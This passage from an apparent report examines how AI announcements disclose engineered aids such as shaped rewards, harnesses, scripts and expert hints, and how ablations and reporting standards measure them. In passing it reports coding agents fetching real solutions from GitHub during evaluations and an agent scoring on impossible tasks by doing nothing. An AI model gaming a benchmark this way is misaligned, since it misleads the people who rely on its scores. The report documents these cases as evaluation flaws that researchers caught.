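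The claim is accurate but narrow. Earlier systems had learned from recordings of human players or from a planned sequence of tasks (a curriculum), and DreamerV3 used neither. But its reward still guided it through the intermediate steps. The agent received +1 the first time in each episode that it obtained each of 12 items, starting with a log and ending with the diamond. It also received a list of the items it had already obtained, which indicated its progress.

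The team described these rewards as "sparse", which is accurate by the field's standards, since an episode can last 36,000 steps and contains at most 12 of them. A reader outside the field could easily take "sparse" to mean a reward for the diamond alone. The 12 milestones came from an existing Minecraft competition, so the team did not invent them to help its system.

The researchers also made the game easier to control. A Minecraft player breaks a block by holding down a button. The agent makes 20 decisions a second, so it may have to choose to press the button hundreds of times in a row. DreamerV3 chooses its actions partly at random. Even with a 99% chance of pressing the button at each step, it would press it for 200 steps in a row only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The team therefore made blocks break faster, as earlier researchers had. It also kept the jump key pressed for a fifth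 of a second at a time and used the competition's ready-made actions for crafting items.

These aids do not explain why DreamerV3 did better than other algorithms, because Hafner and colleagues gave the others the same rewards. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, compared with 7.1 for the best of the three alternatives, none of which found a diamond. The comparison does not show whether DreamerV3 could have found one without the milestones.

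The word "collects" also needs qualifying. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end they found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, about one in 250. The 2023 paper gives that figure in the caption of a supplementary chart.

The 2025 *Nature* version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, is clearer about the controls, and mentions both the faster block-breaking and the crafting actions in its main text. The public project page, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, mentions neither, and refers to "sparse rewards" without listing the milestones. It includes uncut videos and a link to the paper.

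Two news reports disclosed more than the project page did. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* gives the system all the credit in its headline, but explains the 12 rewards and how they led the agent toward the diamond. The German news report *Study*, from heise online, says the system had "a little help" with breaking blocks. The developers had room for these facts too, since reporters could fit them into a short article.

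The next version, Dreamer 4, still used intermediate steps. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a sequence of prompts guided it through intermediate tasks toward the diamond.

### AlphaGeometry's two halves

AlphaGeometry is the only case in the table whose summary names the most important engineered part. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained in the abstract of *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* that a language model guides a "symbolic deduction engine", a conventional program that applies the rules of geometry.

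The engine starts with the facts in the problem and deduces everything it can. If it does not reach the conclusion, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line. The engine then tries again with the new point, and the two take turns until they find a proof or run out of attempts. Training also depended on the engine, which the researchers used to generate the 100 million theorems and proofs that the language model learned from.

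"Without human demonstrations" is therefore a fair title. The model learned from no human proofs, although people wrote the engine's rules. The paper also reports how well the engine performs without the model, on 30 geometry problems from past olympiads:

| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Existing deduction program | 7 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| New engine (existing program plus algebra) | 14 |
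| New engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| New engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The abstract compares the 25 olympiad problems AlphaGeometry solved with the previous best of ten. The new engine alone accounts for four of the 15 extra problems, though a reader might credit them all to the language model. Adding the model accounts for the other 11. AlphaGeometry also solved seven more problems than the best version that used hand-written rules, which is still a large improvement, and Trinh and colleagues gave that version a comparable amount of computing. The gap was much smaller on a broader set of 231 problems, where the version with hand-written rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%.

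The researchers also had to rewrite the problems in a specialized language that could express only 75% of the olympiad geometry problems they considered, even excluding those involving combinatorics. The paper states this plainly and warns that the comparison with human contestants, who read the questions in ordinary language, is only approximate. However, the abstract compares the system with an average gold medalist without this warning. Experts again had to translate the problems when DeepMind entered two later systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the 2024 olympiad.

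AlphaGeometry shows that a developer can name an engineered part in the summary without making the result look trivial. The abstract calls the combination of learned and engineered parts "neuro-symbolic", and that term was a selling point. Developers may find it harder to disclose a shaped reward or a human hint, because these make a system look less capable rather than more sophisticated.

### Cases the table misses

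These fourteen cases are not a random sample of AI announcements, so the six that were quiet about their engineered parts can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole industry. Famous results tend to come from large laboratories with the staff to write long papers, and they attract critics who find omissions. A start-up's product video may get neither a paper nor a critic, so disclosure could be much less common there.

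The table also leaves out prominent cases, including Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and Google's chip-placement system, whose critics dispute how much it owed to its starting placements. The table has so few rows that adding even two could noticeably change the proportions.

A more serious problem is that the table cannot capture parts that remain hidden. Every case had to include a disclosure by the people responsible, so the count of undisclosed parts is zero by design, and the true number is unknown. Luck can decide which parts come to light. If the operator's hand had stayed out of the frame, the Optimus video might have passed as autonomous.

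The table also leaves out disputed cases. The Navier–Stokes proof would count as a case of undisclosed engineering if OpenAI's staff gave its agents the approach, an accusation the company denies. Most of these omissions bias the table in the same direction, so it probably makes developers look more open than they are.

### Wider counts of disclosure

Systematic counts avoid some of these problems. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed systems that carry out scientific research, such as programs that propose a hypothesis, run experiments and write up the results. They searched for relevant work, narrowed 125 candidates to 35, and examined 24 working systems in detail. They studied papers and released materials instead of announcements, but several of their questions are about the same kinds of component:

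| What the developers disclosed | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| At least one point where people contribute | 21 |
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How they selected the reported results | 16 |
| Random seeds or records of the runs | 9 |

Most of the developers acknowledged some human involvement, such as choosing the topic or supplying a template, but they were less open about how they selected results. For a third of the systems, readers could not find out how the published result was chosen or how many attempts it came from. Only nine released seeds or records that would help an outsider reproduce a run.

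Ding and colleagues also rated each system's autonomy and marked the ratings that were based only on the developers' claims. Nine systems reached the level at which a system uses its own results to decide what to do next. For one of them, Claw AI Lab, the released material did not show how this worked. For seven others, there was evidence of a working loop, but the system responded to an internal score or a similar automatic measure. Only one, a materials-science system from 2020, used an outside check to choose its next step. It relied on physical measurements and predates today's language-model agents.

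The ratings are rough. A second person independently coded ten of the systems, and the two coders agreed 50% of the time on the level of autonomy, 60% on whether the developers had disclosed their selection method, and 90% on which materials they had released. The second coder read only the abstracts, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Still, if trained readers differ this much about how autonomous a system is, the public can learn very little from the word "autonomous" in an announcement that doesn't describe what people did.

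Human authors have the reverse duty, to disclose help from AI, and one survey counted how often mathematics papers include such a statement. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 new preprints in two fields over five days in September 2026. Of these, 85 (55.9%) contained no statement about AI, 53 (34.9%) reported using it for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it only for such things as language or figures, and six stated that the authors had not used it.

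De Bie thought the true share using AI for mathematics was probably higher than a third. The 85 papers with no statement about AI use don't show whether this is true, because their authors may have used AI heavily or not at all. De Bie therefore asked authors to include a statement even if they had used no AI. Some of those who replied promised to add a statement, while others refused to name the model they had used.

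De Bie's sample is less selective than the table of famous announcements because it includes every paper from the chosen week, whether or not anyone had complained about it. It covers only two branches of mathematics, and its authors had different motives from a company promoting a product. Still, a statement about AI takes one sentence to write, and more than half of the papers did not have one, so voluntary disclosure can evidently fail even when people have little to hide.

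## Measuring how much each engineered part contributed

Disclosing an engineered part does not show whether the result depended on it. OpenAI described the scripts that bought items for its Dota 2 system, but nobody has shown whether the system would have beaten OG without them. To find out, developers need to run an ablation, which means testing the system again with the part removed.

### How to run an ablation

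Developers should first write down the exact claim and how they will score it. They should then remove one engineered part, or replace it with the simplest substitute that still works.

Comparing an engineered part with a weak substitute makes the part look more valuable than it is. Goedel-Architect, a system that proves theorems in the formal language Lean, draws up a plan and assigns separate agents to its steps. Its developers compared it with a simple baseline that solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample from a university mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, run in a better simple loop with no planning stage, solved 89.0% of the full set with one attempt at each problem.

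Counting attempts is not enough to compare these systems. One attempt by Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its plan, while one attempt by another system, AxProverBase, can include 50 rounds of work, and both teams report the result as a single attempt. Comparing costs is fairer. Moalla and colleagues estimated that their loop solved 598 of the 672 problems for $1.08 each, and that Goedel-Architect solved 597 for $1.47 each. They were comparing their own system with a rival, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

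Other conditions need to stay the same too. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, held constant the tasks, the model version, the amount of text the model could read at once, the time limit and the set of random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).

To measure the contribution of a part that shaped training, developers have to train a new system without it. Switching off a shaped reward after training would change nothing, because the finished policy no longer uses it. Removing a harness without retraining can instead overstate the harness's contribution. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which models trained in one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Some of that loss comes from the model having adapted to the first harness. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent whose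 developers avoided this problem by testing GPT-5.4, which they had not trained for either harness, in both their own harness and an earlier one. GPT-5.4 found 4.2 percentage points more of the relevant material in the new harness, a gain that did not come from their training.

The last step is to repeat everything and report the uncertainty. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An unchanged agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation persisted at a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choices. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their calculations imply that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and a gain of 1 point about 36. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because random error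 shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Suppose that a laboratory announces a score of 60% on a set of hard problems. Its system consists of a model, a harness and hints from experts, and the laboratory has tested every combination:

| Invented system | Score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% |
| Model with harness | 35% |
| Model with expert hints | 30% |
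| Model with both | 60% |

Removing the harness from the full system lowers the score by 30 points (from 60 to 30), and removing the hints lowers it by 25 (from 60 to 35). These losses add up to 55 points, although the two parts together raised the score by only 40.

The numbers don't match because each part makes the other more effective. The harness alone adds 15 points and the hints alone add 10, which makes 25. Another 15 points appear only when the model has both, perhaps because the harness lets it test a hint before relying on it. Removing either part loses those 15 points, so adding the two losses together counts them twice.

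One remedy is to average over the orders in which the laboratory could have added the parts. The harness adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 22.5. The hints add 10 or 25, an average of 17.5. The averages sum to 40, as they should. They are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

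φᵢ = the average, over all n! orders, of [score with i and the parts before it − score with only the parts before it].

Removing one part at a time can also make important parts look useless. If the model alone would score 20%, adding either the harness or the hints would raise that to 55%, and adding both would raise it to 60%, then removing either one from the full system would lower the score by only 5 points. A careless reader might conclude that neither mattered.

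The Shapley value divides credit among the parts but does not predict how the system would perform without one of them. In the first example, the system scores 35% without experts, but subtracting their 17.5-point share from 60 would give 42.5%. Publishing all four scores is better than publishing only the shares, because readers can then calculate whichever figure they need.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common harness parts: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism. On a set of 100 school mathematics problems, a small model with all five answered 24% correctly. Removing only the planning instructions raised this to 42%. Planning had a negative Shapley value on these problems and on a second set of questions, meaning that adding it to combinations of the other parts hurt performance on average.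 An announcement that credited all five parts for the system's success would have been wrong about at least the planning instructions.

### Code-level choices in reinforcement learning

Well before language-model harnesses became common, reinforcement learning researchers had trouble telling which parts of a method produced its results. OpenAI trained both OpenAI Five and the robot hand with PPO, a refinement of an older algorithm called TRPO. Both algorithms try to keep the policy from changing too much in one training step. Many researchers credited PPO's better results to clipping, its new way of limiting that change.

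Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO program also included nine smaller choices, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Papers mentioned these in passing or not at all. The researchers therefore built the two missing combinations, PPO without the code-level choices and TRPO with similar ones. They trained at least 80 agents for each of these average rewards on three simulated robots:

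| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code-level choices | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code-level choices | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| Standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On the walker, standard PPO beat TRPO by 501 points. Averaging over both orders, as in the invented example, credits 408 of these points to the code-level choices and 93 to the new algorithm. On the humanoid, TRPO with the code-level choices beat standard PPO, so the new algorithm gets negative credit.

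The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the improved TRPO had one adjustment of its own. Engstrom and colleagues also had only enough computing power to test every combination of four of the nine choices. Still, the pattern is the same on all three robots, and they tuned the settings of each version separately. Without separate tuning, a version can do worse in an ablation merely because its settings were chosen for a different one.

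Most of these choices are general programming techniques that weren't designed for one task, so they fall outside this report's definition of an engineered component. They matter here because researchers credited the wrong part of PPO even though its code was public, which shows that disclosing what a system contains does not replace testing it.

### Aletheia and the problems it had already solved

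Feng, Trinh and colleagues tested an entire harness at once in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's February paper on Aletheia, the mathematical research agent that later attempted First Proof. Aletheia uses one model to write, check and revise a solution, and it can also search the web. They ran it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and found that 13 of its answers correctly addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

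Deep Think, the system behind Google's 2025 olympiad result, solved 8 of those 13 problems using the same base model as Aletheia and about twice as much computing per problem. The extra computing favors Deep Think, which makes Aletheia's lead more impressive.

The choice of problems favors Aletheia. The researchers had picked the problems it solved, so it was certain to score 13 out of 13. Deep Think could only tie or lose, and would get no credit for solving any of the other 687 problems.

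This bias could be large enough to explain the whole gap. Suppose the two systems were equally good, and each had a 60% chance of solving any of 22 problems within reach. Aletheia would solve about 13, and Deep Think would solve about 8 of those 13. A second run of Aletheia would probably also solve about 8 of them. A fairer test would run both systems on all 700 problems, or on a random sample chosen in advance, though grading the answers would take experts a long time.

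Aletheia had found an already published solution to five of the 13 problems. Deep Think solved only one of those five, but seven of the other eight. Aletheia's lead on this set may therefore come more from searching the literature than from checking and revising proofs. With so few problems, this is only a guess, but the researchers could test it by running Aletheia without web access.

A set of 30 olympiad-style problems, chosen independently of what Aletheia had solved, provides better evidence that the checking helps. Without internet access, Aletheia scored 95.1% on these problems, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any amount of computing tested. Feng and colleagues couldn't control exactly how much computing Aletheia used, but they reported that it scored higher even when Deep Think used more.

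Their second comparison used prompts from five research papers to which AI had contributed, and here the two systems used similar amounts of computing in total. The researchers counted three successes for Deep Think:

- It reproduced the answer used in a paper on arithmetic volumes.
- It "essentially succeeded" on a generalization of one Erdős problem, although the original conversation was too messy to repeat exactly.
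- It found a satisfactory bound for a paper on decision processes, but a weaker one than Aletheia's.

It failed on the more important of two prompts for a paper about networks and on all three prompts for a paper about structure constants called eigenweights.

The eigenweights failure matters most because Google presents that paper as mathematics that AI produced without human intervention. The failure is reasonable evidence that the harness was material to that claim, though several runs of each system would have been more convincing. These prompts also come from successful projects, so the selection problem remains, but it is less one-sided than before because an earlier version of Deep Think had already solved the problems behind the first and third successes.

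### Changing the help while keeping the model

Companies often report that a new harness raised a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. To judge such a gap, readers need to know how much the score varies when the same harness is run again.

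To measure the harness's effect, Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult tasks, switching the harness changed whether the model passed or failed on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run with the same harness. Switching the model changed the result on 26%.

No harness was best for every model. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a long reply was cut off. With another model and a different set of tasks, it led one of them by 14 points. A company that reports a gain from its harness should therefore name the model, because the gain may not carry over to other models. The harness had a large effect on cost. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

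The study also shows how easily a single run can mislead. With one model on 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, two of them differed by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. In early trials with web access, some of the models downloaded the real solution from GitHub 71% of the time. Those runs would have measured how well the agents could find the answers, so the researchers discarded them and cut off internet access.

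The comparison shows only that the more elaborate harnesses did not reliably beat the simplest one, which supplied a single tool. It does not show that harnesses barely matter, because all three let the model run commands and read the results, and the model could not have done the tasks without that.

Harnesses have made far more difference on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores showed. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) suggests a reason. In an artificial task, an agent whose harness dropped old messages still succeeded every time if it could look up a forgotten fact. When it couldn't, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. A coding agent can usually reopen a file, but an agent that has worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game can't look them up.

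Lencevicius also changed the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness into the stronger kind one step at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games:

| Change to the harness | Average score afterward | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.2 | |
| Summarize old messages instead of dropping them | 63.1 | 86% |
| Remove the invitation to take notes | 36.3 | −43% |
| Send back the model's earlier reasoning | 71.8 | 57% |

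These shares depend on the order of the steps, as in the invented example, and this experiment followed only one order. Adding the earlier reasoning before removing the notes might have helped much less, since the notes could already have preserved what the model needed.

The shares also depend heavily on luck, because each score comes from one counted run per game. In one game, Lencevicius changed a setting and replaced a run that had scored 71.4 with one that scored 18.1. Counting the old run instead would cut the share for earlier reasoning from 57% to 35%. The paper discloses this, and also that the games were chosen because the gap between the harnesses was large. The experiment is therefore better evidence that several parts of the harness mattered than of how much each one contributed.

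Researchers can test expert advice in the same way. ShinkaEvolve uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs to find better answers to mathematical problems. Its standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that the system matched its published result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three runs without most of them. This is consistent with the hints having helped, but if they made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would succeed one time in five by chance.

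They found a clearer human contribution in how people set up a different problem. Several systems, including Google's AlphaEvolve, had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that a program could search a wider range of functions, every method they tried reached 0.3482, including one that simply asked a model for many programs and kept the best. An announcement that credited the search system with that result would have left out the researchers' restatement of the problem, which mattered most.

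### When an ablation costs too much

Testing every combination of two parts takes four versions of a system, but five parts take 32, and each version needs several runs. Developers can instead test the full system, the bare system, the bare system with each part added on its own, and the full system with each part removed on its own, which takes 12 versions for five parts. If adding a part to the bare system improves performance by much more or less than removing it from the full system reduces it, that part interacts with the others, and the developers can use their remaining runs to test combinations that include it.

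They can also run the ablation on a smaller scale, as OpenAI did when it trained a small Dota 2 agent with a reward only for winning. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another program-writing system, reports that its most detailed ablations used a single model because a full set would have been too expensive. But an effect may change with scale. In Liu's experiments, adding self-criticism to tools lowered a small model's score on a set of factual questions from 0.28 to 0.21, but raised a larger model's score from 0.37 to 0.44. A small-scale result should therefore come with the size of the system that produced it.

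A third option is to test the engineered part without the learned one. This often takes little compute, because a conventional program needs no training. For example, the AlphaGeometry researchers ran their deduction engine without the language model. This test measures how much the engineered part can do alone, but not how much the learned part would lose without it.

Some contributions are almost impossible to measure afterward. To find out how much Levent Alpöge's guidance contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone would have to rerun the same version of Claude without that guidance or access to the published proof. If nobody runs such a test, the announcement should state that the contribution is unknown. For the invented system, it could say, "Experts gave the model hints on some problems, and we have not tested how it performs without them." This would keep readers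 from assuming that the hints made no difference.

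## What existing reporting standards and laws require

Researchers, journals and governments have written many disclosure rules, but nearly all apply to papers, model documentation, or information that a regulator can request. A laboratory that leaves an engineered component out of a scientific paper may break the rules of a conference or journal, but omitting it from a blog post usually breaks no rule unless the post misleads customers or investors.

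In a comparison of ten sets of rules, the standards generally call for enough detail to reproduce a paper, though most are voluntary and the best-known checklist lets authors answer "no". Few of them cover human help during a run, and almost nothing except the law on deception governs the wording of an announcement.

### The main standards

Machine learning researchers began writing checklists because they often could not reproduce each other's results. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, made a reproducibility checklist part of paper submission in 2019, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe. Version 2.0 of that checklist, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), fits on one page. NeurIPS has since adopted a broader checklist of its own, which had 16 questions in 2026. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists 32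 items for scientists in any field to report when they use machine learning.

Other standards apply to a system instead of a paper. In 2019, researchers at Google proposed model cards, short documents that describe a trained model's intended uses, data and performance. Large developers now publish much longer versions, often called system cards, when they release a model. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, by Gilbert and colleagues (2022), proposes a similar document for systems that learn from rewards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

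The comparison also includes a checklist for building tests of AI agents, the medical guideline CONSORT-AI, the code policy of the journal *Nature*, and the European Union's AI Act.

### Rewards, actions and scripts

Reward Reports cover training most thoroughly. The template includes the question "How was the reward function engineered?", and designers who combined several reward terms have to explain how they chose the weights. Designers also describe the states, observations and actions. OpenAI would have had to publish most of its Dota 2 reward table to complete this part of the template.

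Designers must also list any measures they used to tune the system but left out of the reward. For OpenAI Five, these would have included the win rates the team compared when it chose the scripted purchases. Each report also has a dated log of changes, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the key difference between their template and other documentation. They completed sample reports for several systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

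Scripted routines are harder to place in the template. The closest item requires designers to report "engineering tricks" that had a surprisingly strong effect on performance, such as a hard-coded sequence of training tasks. A team that expected its script to help could reasonably leave it out as unsurprising. Replacing "surprisingly strong" with "strong" would close this gap.

The general checklists cover the same parts less directly. Under the 2020 reproducibility checklist, authors provide "a clear description of the mathematical setting, algorithm, and/or model". In reinforcement learning, the mathematical setting includes the reward and the set of possible actions, but a careless author could describe the learning algorithm in detail and mention the actions only in passing.

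Authors who submit to NeurIPS have to state whether they specified "all the training details". They may put the full details in an appendix or in their code, as long as the important ones are in the main paper. DeepMind's Capture the Flag paper would probably have met this requirement, but the requirement would not have applied to the company's vaguer announcement.

REFORMS includes the loss function, the quantity that training is designed to minimize, which plays a role similar to the reward. It has no item on actions. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it mainly for studies that predict an outcome from data, such as which patients will become ill, and the systems in such studies usually take no actions.

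Human data is the best-covered component, because almost every standard has an item on datasets. NeurIPS authors who paid people to produce or label data should also provide the instructions they gave and how much they paid. But questions about data can miss human knowledge that isn't in a dataset. OpenAI's acknowledgments, for example, thanked one person for item builds and another for a strategy, and an author could answer every question about data without mentioning either.

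### Harnesses and the number of attempts

STREAM is the most useful of the ten for a result that depends on a harness. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, where a company might understate what its model can do by using a weak harness. A company announcing a success might instead overstate its model's abilities, but readers need the same facts to detect either problem.

To meet the minimum standard, developers must describe how they prompted the model, how they sampled its answers (for example, "Best-of-N"), and which tools and scaffolding (also called the harness) it had. For full credit, they add details such as example prompts and limits on time or length. They also give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the results of any ablations. If they ran no ablations, they must say so.

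McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented model:

| Test conditions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% |
| More scaffolding | 52.6% |
| More scaffolding, higher resource limits, best of five answers | 63.7% |

A company could put any of these figures in a headline. Readers who see the whole table can tell that more than 16 points came from the test conditions. OpenAI could have filled in such a table for its 2025 olympiad result, including the number of parallel attempts, which it withheld.

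Version 1 of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it does not apply to mathematics. McCaslin and colleagues believe STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

Companies may object that their harnesses are trade secrets. STREAM has a procedure for details that are too dangerous to publish, which could work for commercial secrets too. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give outside organizations many details of their tests in private.

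*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist for people who build tests for agents. It encourages them to publish the harness that runs and scores the test, report statistical significance, and show how a trivial agent performs. The last item matters because an agent can sometimes score points by doing nothing. In one benchmark, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, and an agent passed them by leaving everything unchanged. A developer who didn't know that a program could score at least 38% on the airline tasks this way might have credited a model with the same points. The researchers applied their checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, and none satisfied every item on reporting.

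Reporting standards cover the number of attempts less thoroughly. The 2020 reproducibility checklist includes "the exact number of training and evaluation runs". NeurIPS has no such item, but authors should report error bars and disclose whether the project used more computing than the published experiments, for example on failed experiments. A reader could infer from the extra computing that the authors discarded some runs, but not how many or why.

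REFORMS includes the "method for selecting the model(s) reported in the paper". Readers of an AI proof need similar information about how the output was selected. A company could explain exactly why it used one version of its model without disclosing that a mathematician had picked the best of forty proofs.

Claims that a model outperforms people also depend on the conditions under which those people worked. STREAM covers the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and what resources they could use. Kevin Wei and colleagues published a separate checklist for human baselines in 2025. Benchmark developers have rarely reported this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. For the other 48, a claim that a model "outperforms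 humans" could refer to people who had ten seconds per question or ten minutes.

### Human help during a run

CONSORT-AI is the only one of the ten that directly covers human help while the system is running. An international group of researchers published it in 2020 as an extension of CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomized medical trials. It requires investigators to specify "whether there was human–AI interaction in the handling of the input data" and how much expertise the users needed. One item also covers how the system's output contributed to medical decisions.

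Suppose a hospital tests a program that looks for tumors in scans, and a radiographer repeats any blurred scan before the program sees it. The program's accuracy then depends partly on the radiographer. Another hospital that bought the program but had nobody to do this job might get worse results. Medical researchers are used to thinking of the software and its users as one treatment, because patients receive the combined effect of both.

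The same reasoning applies to an AI proof. If OpenAI had followed a version of this item for First Proof, it would have stated for each problem whether anyone had suggested a strategy and how much mathematics that person knew. The existing item would need rewording because it covers only the handling of input data, and a hint may come halfway through a proof.

DECIDE-AI, a related guideline from 2022, covers early, usually small clinical studies. Its reporting items include changes that investigators make to the system during a study, with the timing and reason for each. The same kind of reporting would suit Gemini's first Pokémon run, during which Joel Zhang kept improving the harness, and First Proof, during which OpenAI's model was still in training.

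The NeurIPS rules mostly cover the help researchers get from AI systems, rather than the help they give them. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors should describe their use of language models and agents if it is an important or unusual part of their method. An honest description might well include how the authors guided the model, but no item specifically requires it. The checklist's questions about human participants concern fair treatment and consent, so the answers would not normally reveal that a researcher helped a system through a difficult step.

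Newer proposals come closer to what is needed. *AI Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a log in which developers of coding agents record each human intervention, whether it was avoidable, and how much work it took. The log separates "autonomous" successes from "assisted" ones, in which a person's help was essential to the progress or the checking. Ding and colleagues surveyed AI research systems and wrote a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the kind of failure it would help catch. Mathematicians have also proposed norms, including an interaction card for recording exchanges with a model.

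*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record with entries for eight parts of a harness, such as its tools, memory and permissions. Developers would record the harness when they release it and at the start and end of a run. They would also log every important change in between, including who or what requested it.

This record would have included Zhang's decision to add a route planner, but probably not OpenAI's suggestions to retry promising strategies, because a message to the model doesn't change the harness. A complete account of a run therefore needs both a record of the harness and a log of interventions.

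### The ten compared

In the table below, "named" means that the rules mention the component or an obvious equivalent. "General" means that a broader item, such as one on code or training details, would lead a careful author to describe at least part of the component. "No" means that an author could follow every rule without mentioning it.

| Rules | Apply to | Reward | Action space | Scripts | Human data | Harness | Expert advice | Attempts |
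|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Papers | General | General | General | Named | General | No | General |
| *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* | Papers | General | General | General | Named | General | No | Named |
| REFORMS | Papers | General | No | General | Named | General | No | General |
| *Nature*'s code policy | Papers | General | General | General | Named | General | No | No |
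| CONSORT-AI | Reports of medical trials | No | General | No | No | General | Named | General |
| Model cards | Model documents | General | No | No | Named | No | No | General |
| *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* | System documents | Named | Named | General | Named | General | No | No |
| STREAM | Model documents | No | General | General | General | Named | No | Named |
| *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* | Benchmark papers | No | No | General | No | Named | No | General |
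| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Documents for regulators | Named | General | General | Named | General | No | General |

Seven of the ten name human data, two name the harness, two the number of attempts, and one expert advice. None names scripted routines. Another reader might code some of the "general" cells differently, because they depend on a judgment about how much a careful author would include, but the expert advice column is less open to dispute.

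Most of these standards came from researchers who wanted to be able to rerun experiments, which helps explain the pattern. If a team publishes its code, an outsider can usually find the reward, the list of actions and any scripts in it, even if the paper doesn't describe them. But the code won't include a hint that an expert typed into a chat window, or the decision to discard four proofs and publish the fifth. Someone who reran the program without the hint might get a worse result and never learn why.

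No single standard in the table covers all seven components. A laboratory that wanted to disclose them all could combine the reward, action and data items from Reward Reports, the harness and attempts items from STREAM, and an adapted version of the item from CONSORT-AI. It would still have to write its own question about scripts.

### Papers, publicity and enforcement

NeurIPS has the strictest procedure of the machine learning standards. It rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and it publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason, and this is generally not grounds for rejection. For example, they may withhold code because it is proprietary, but they must still give other researchers some way to reproduce or verify the main result.

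NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize authors for being honest about limitations, which makes it less risky for them to disclose a weakness. A company writing a press release has no such protection and may reasonably fear that a frank account will make its result look worse than a competitor's vaguer one.

The first question on the checklist requires authors to say whether the claims in their abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. None of the other scientific standards comes closer to a rule about headlines, but the question does not mention the title or cover blog posts and videos about the paper. If the question had covered titles and the checklist had applied to *Nature*, where the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, a reviewer could have objected to "without human knowledge" in that paper's title.

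NeurIPS has a publicity rule meant to protect anonymous review. Authors who advertise a paper aggressively while it is under review may violate the rule, because reviewers could then find out who wrote it. An exaggerated post published after acceptance would not break it. The conference also asks for a short summary for the general public with each accepted paper, and this summary would be a natural place to say which components were hand-engineered.

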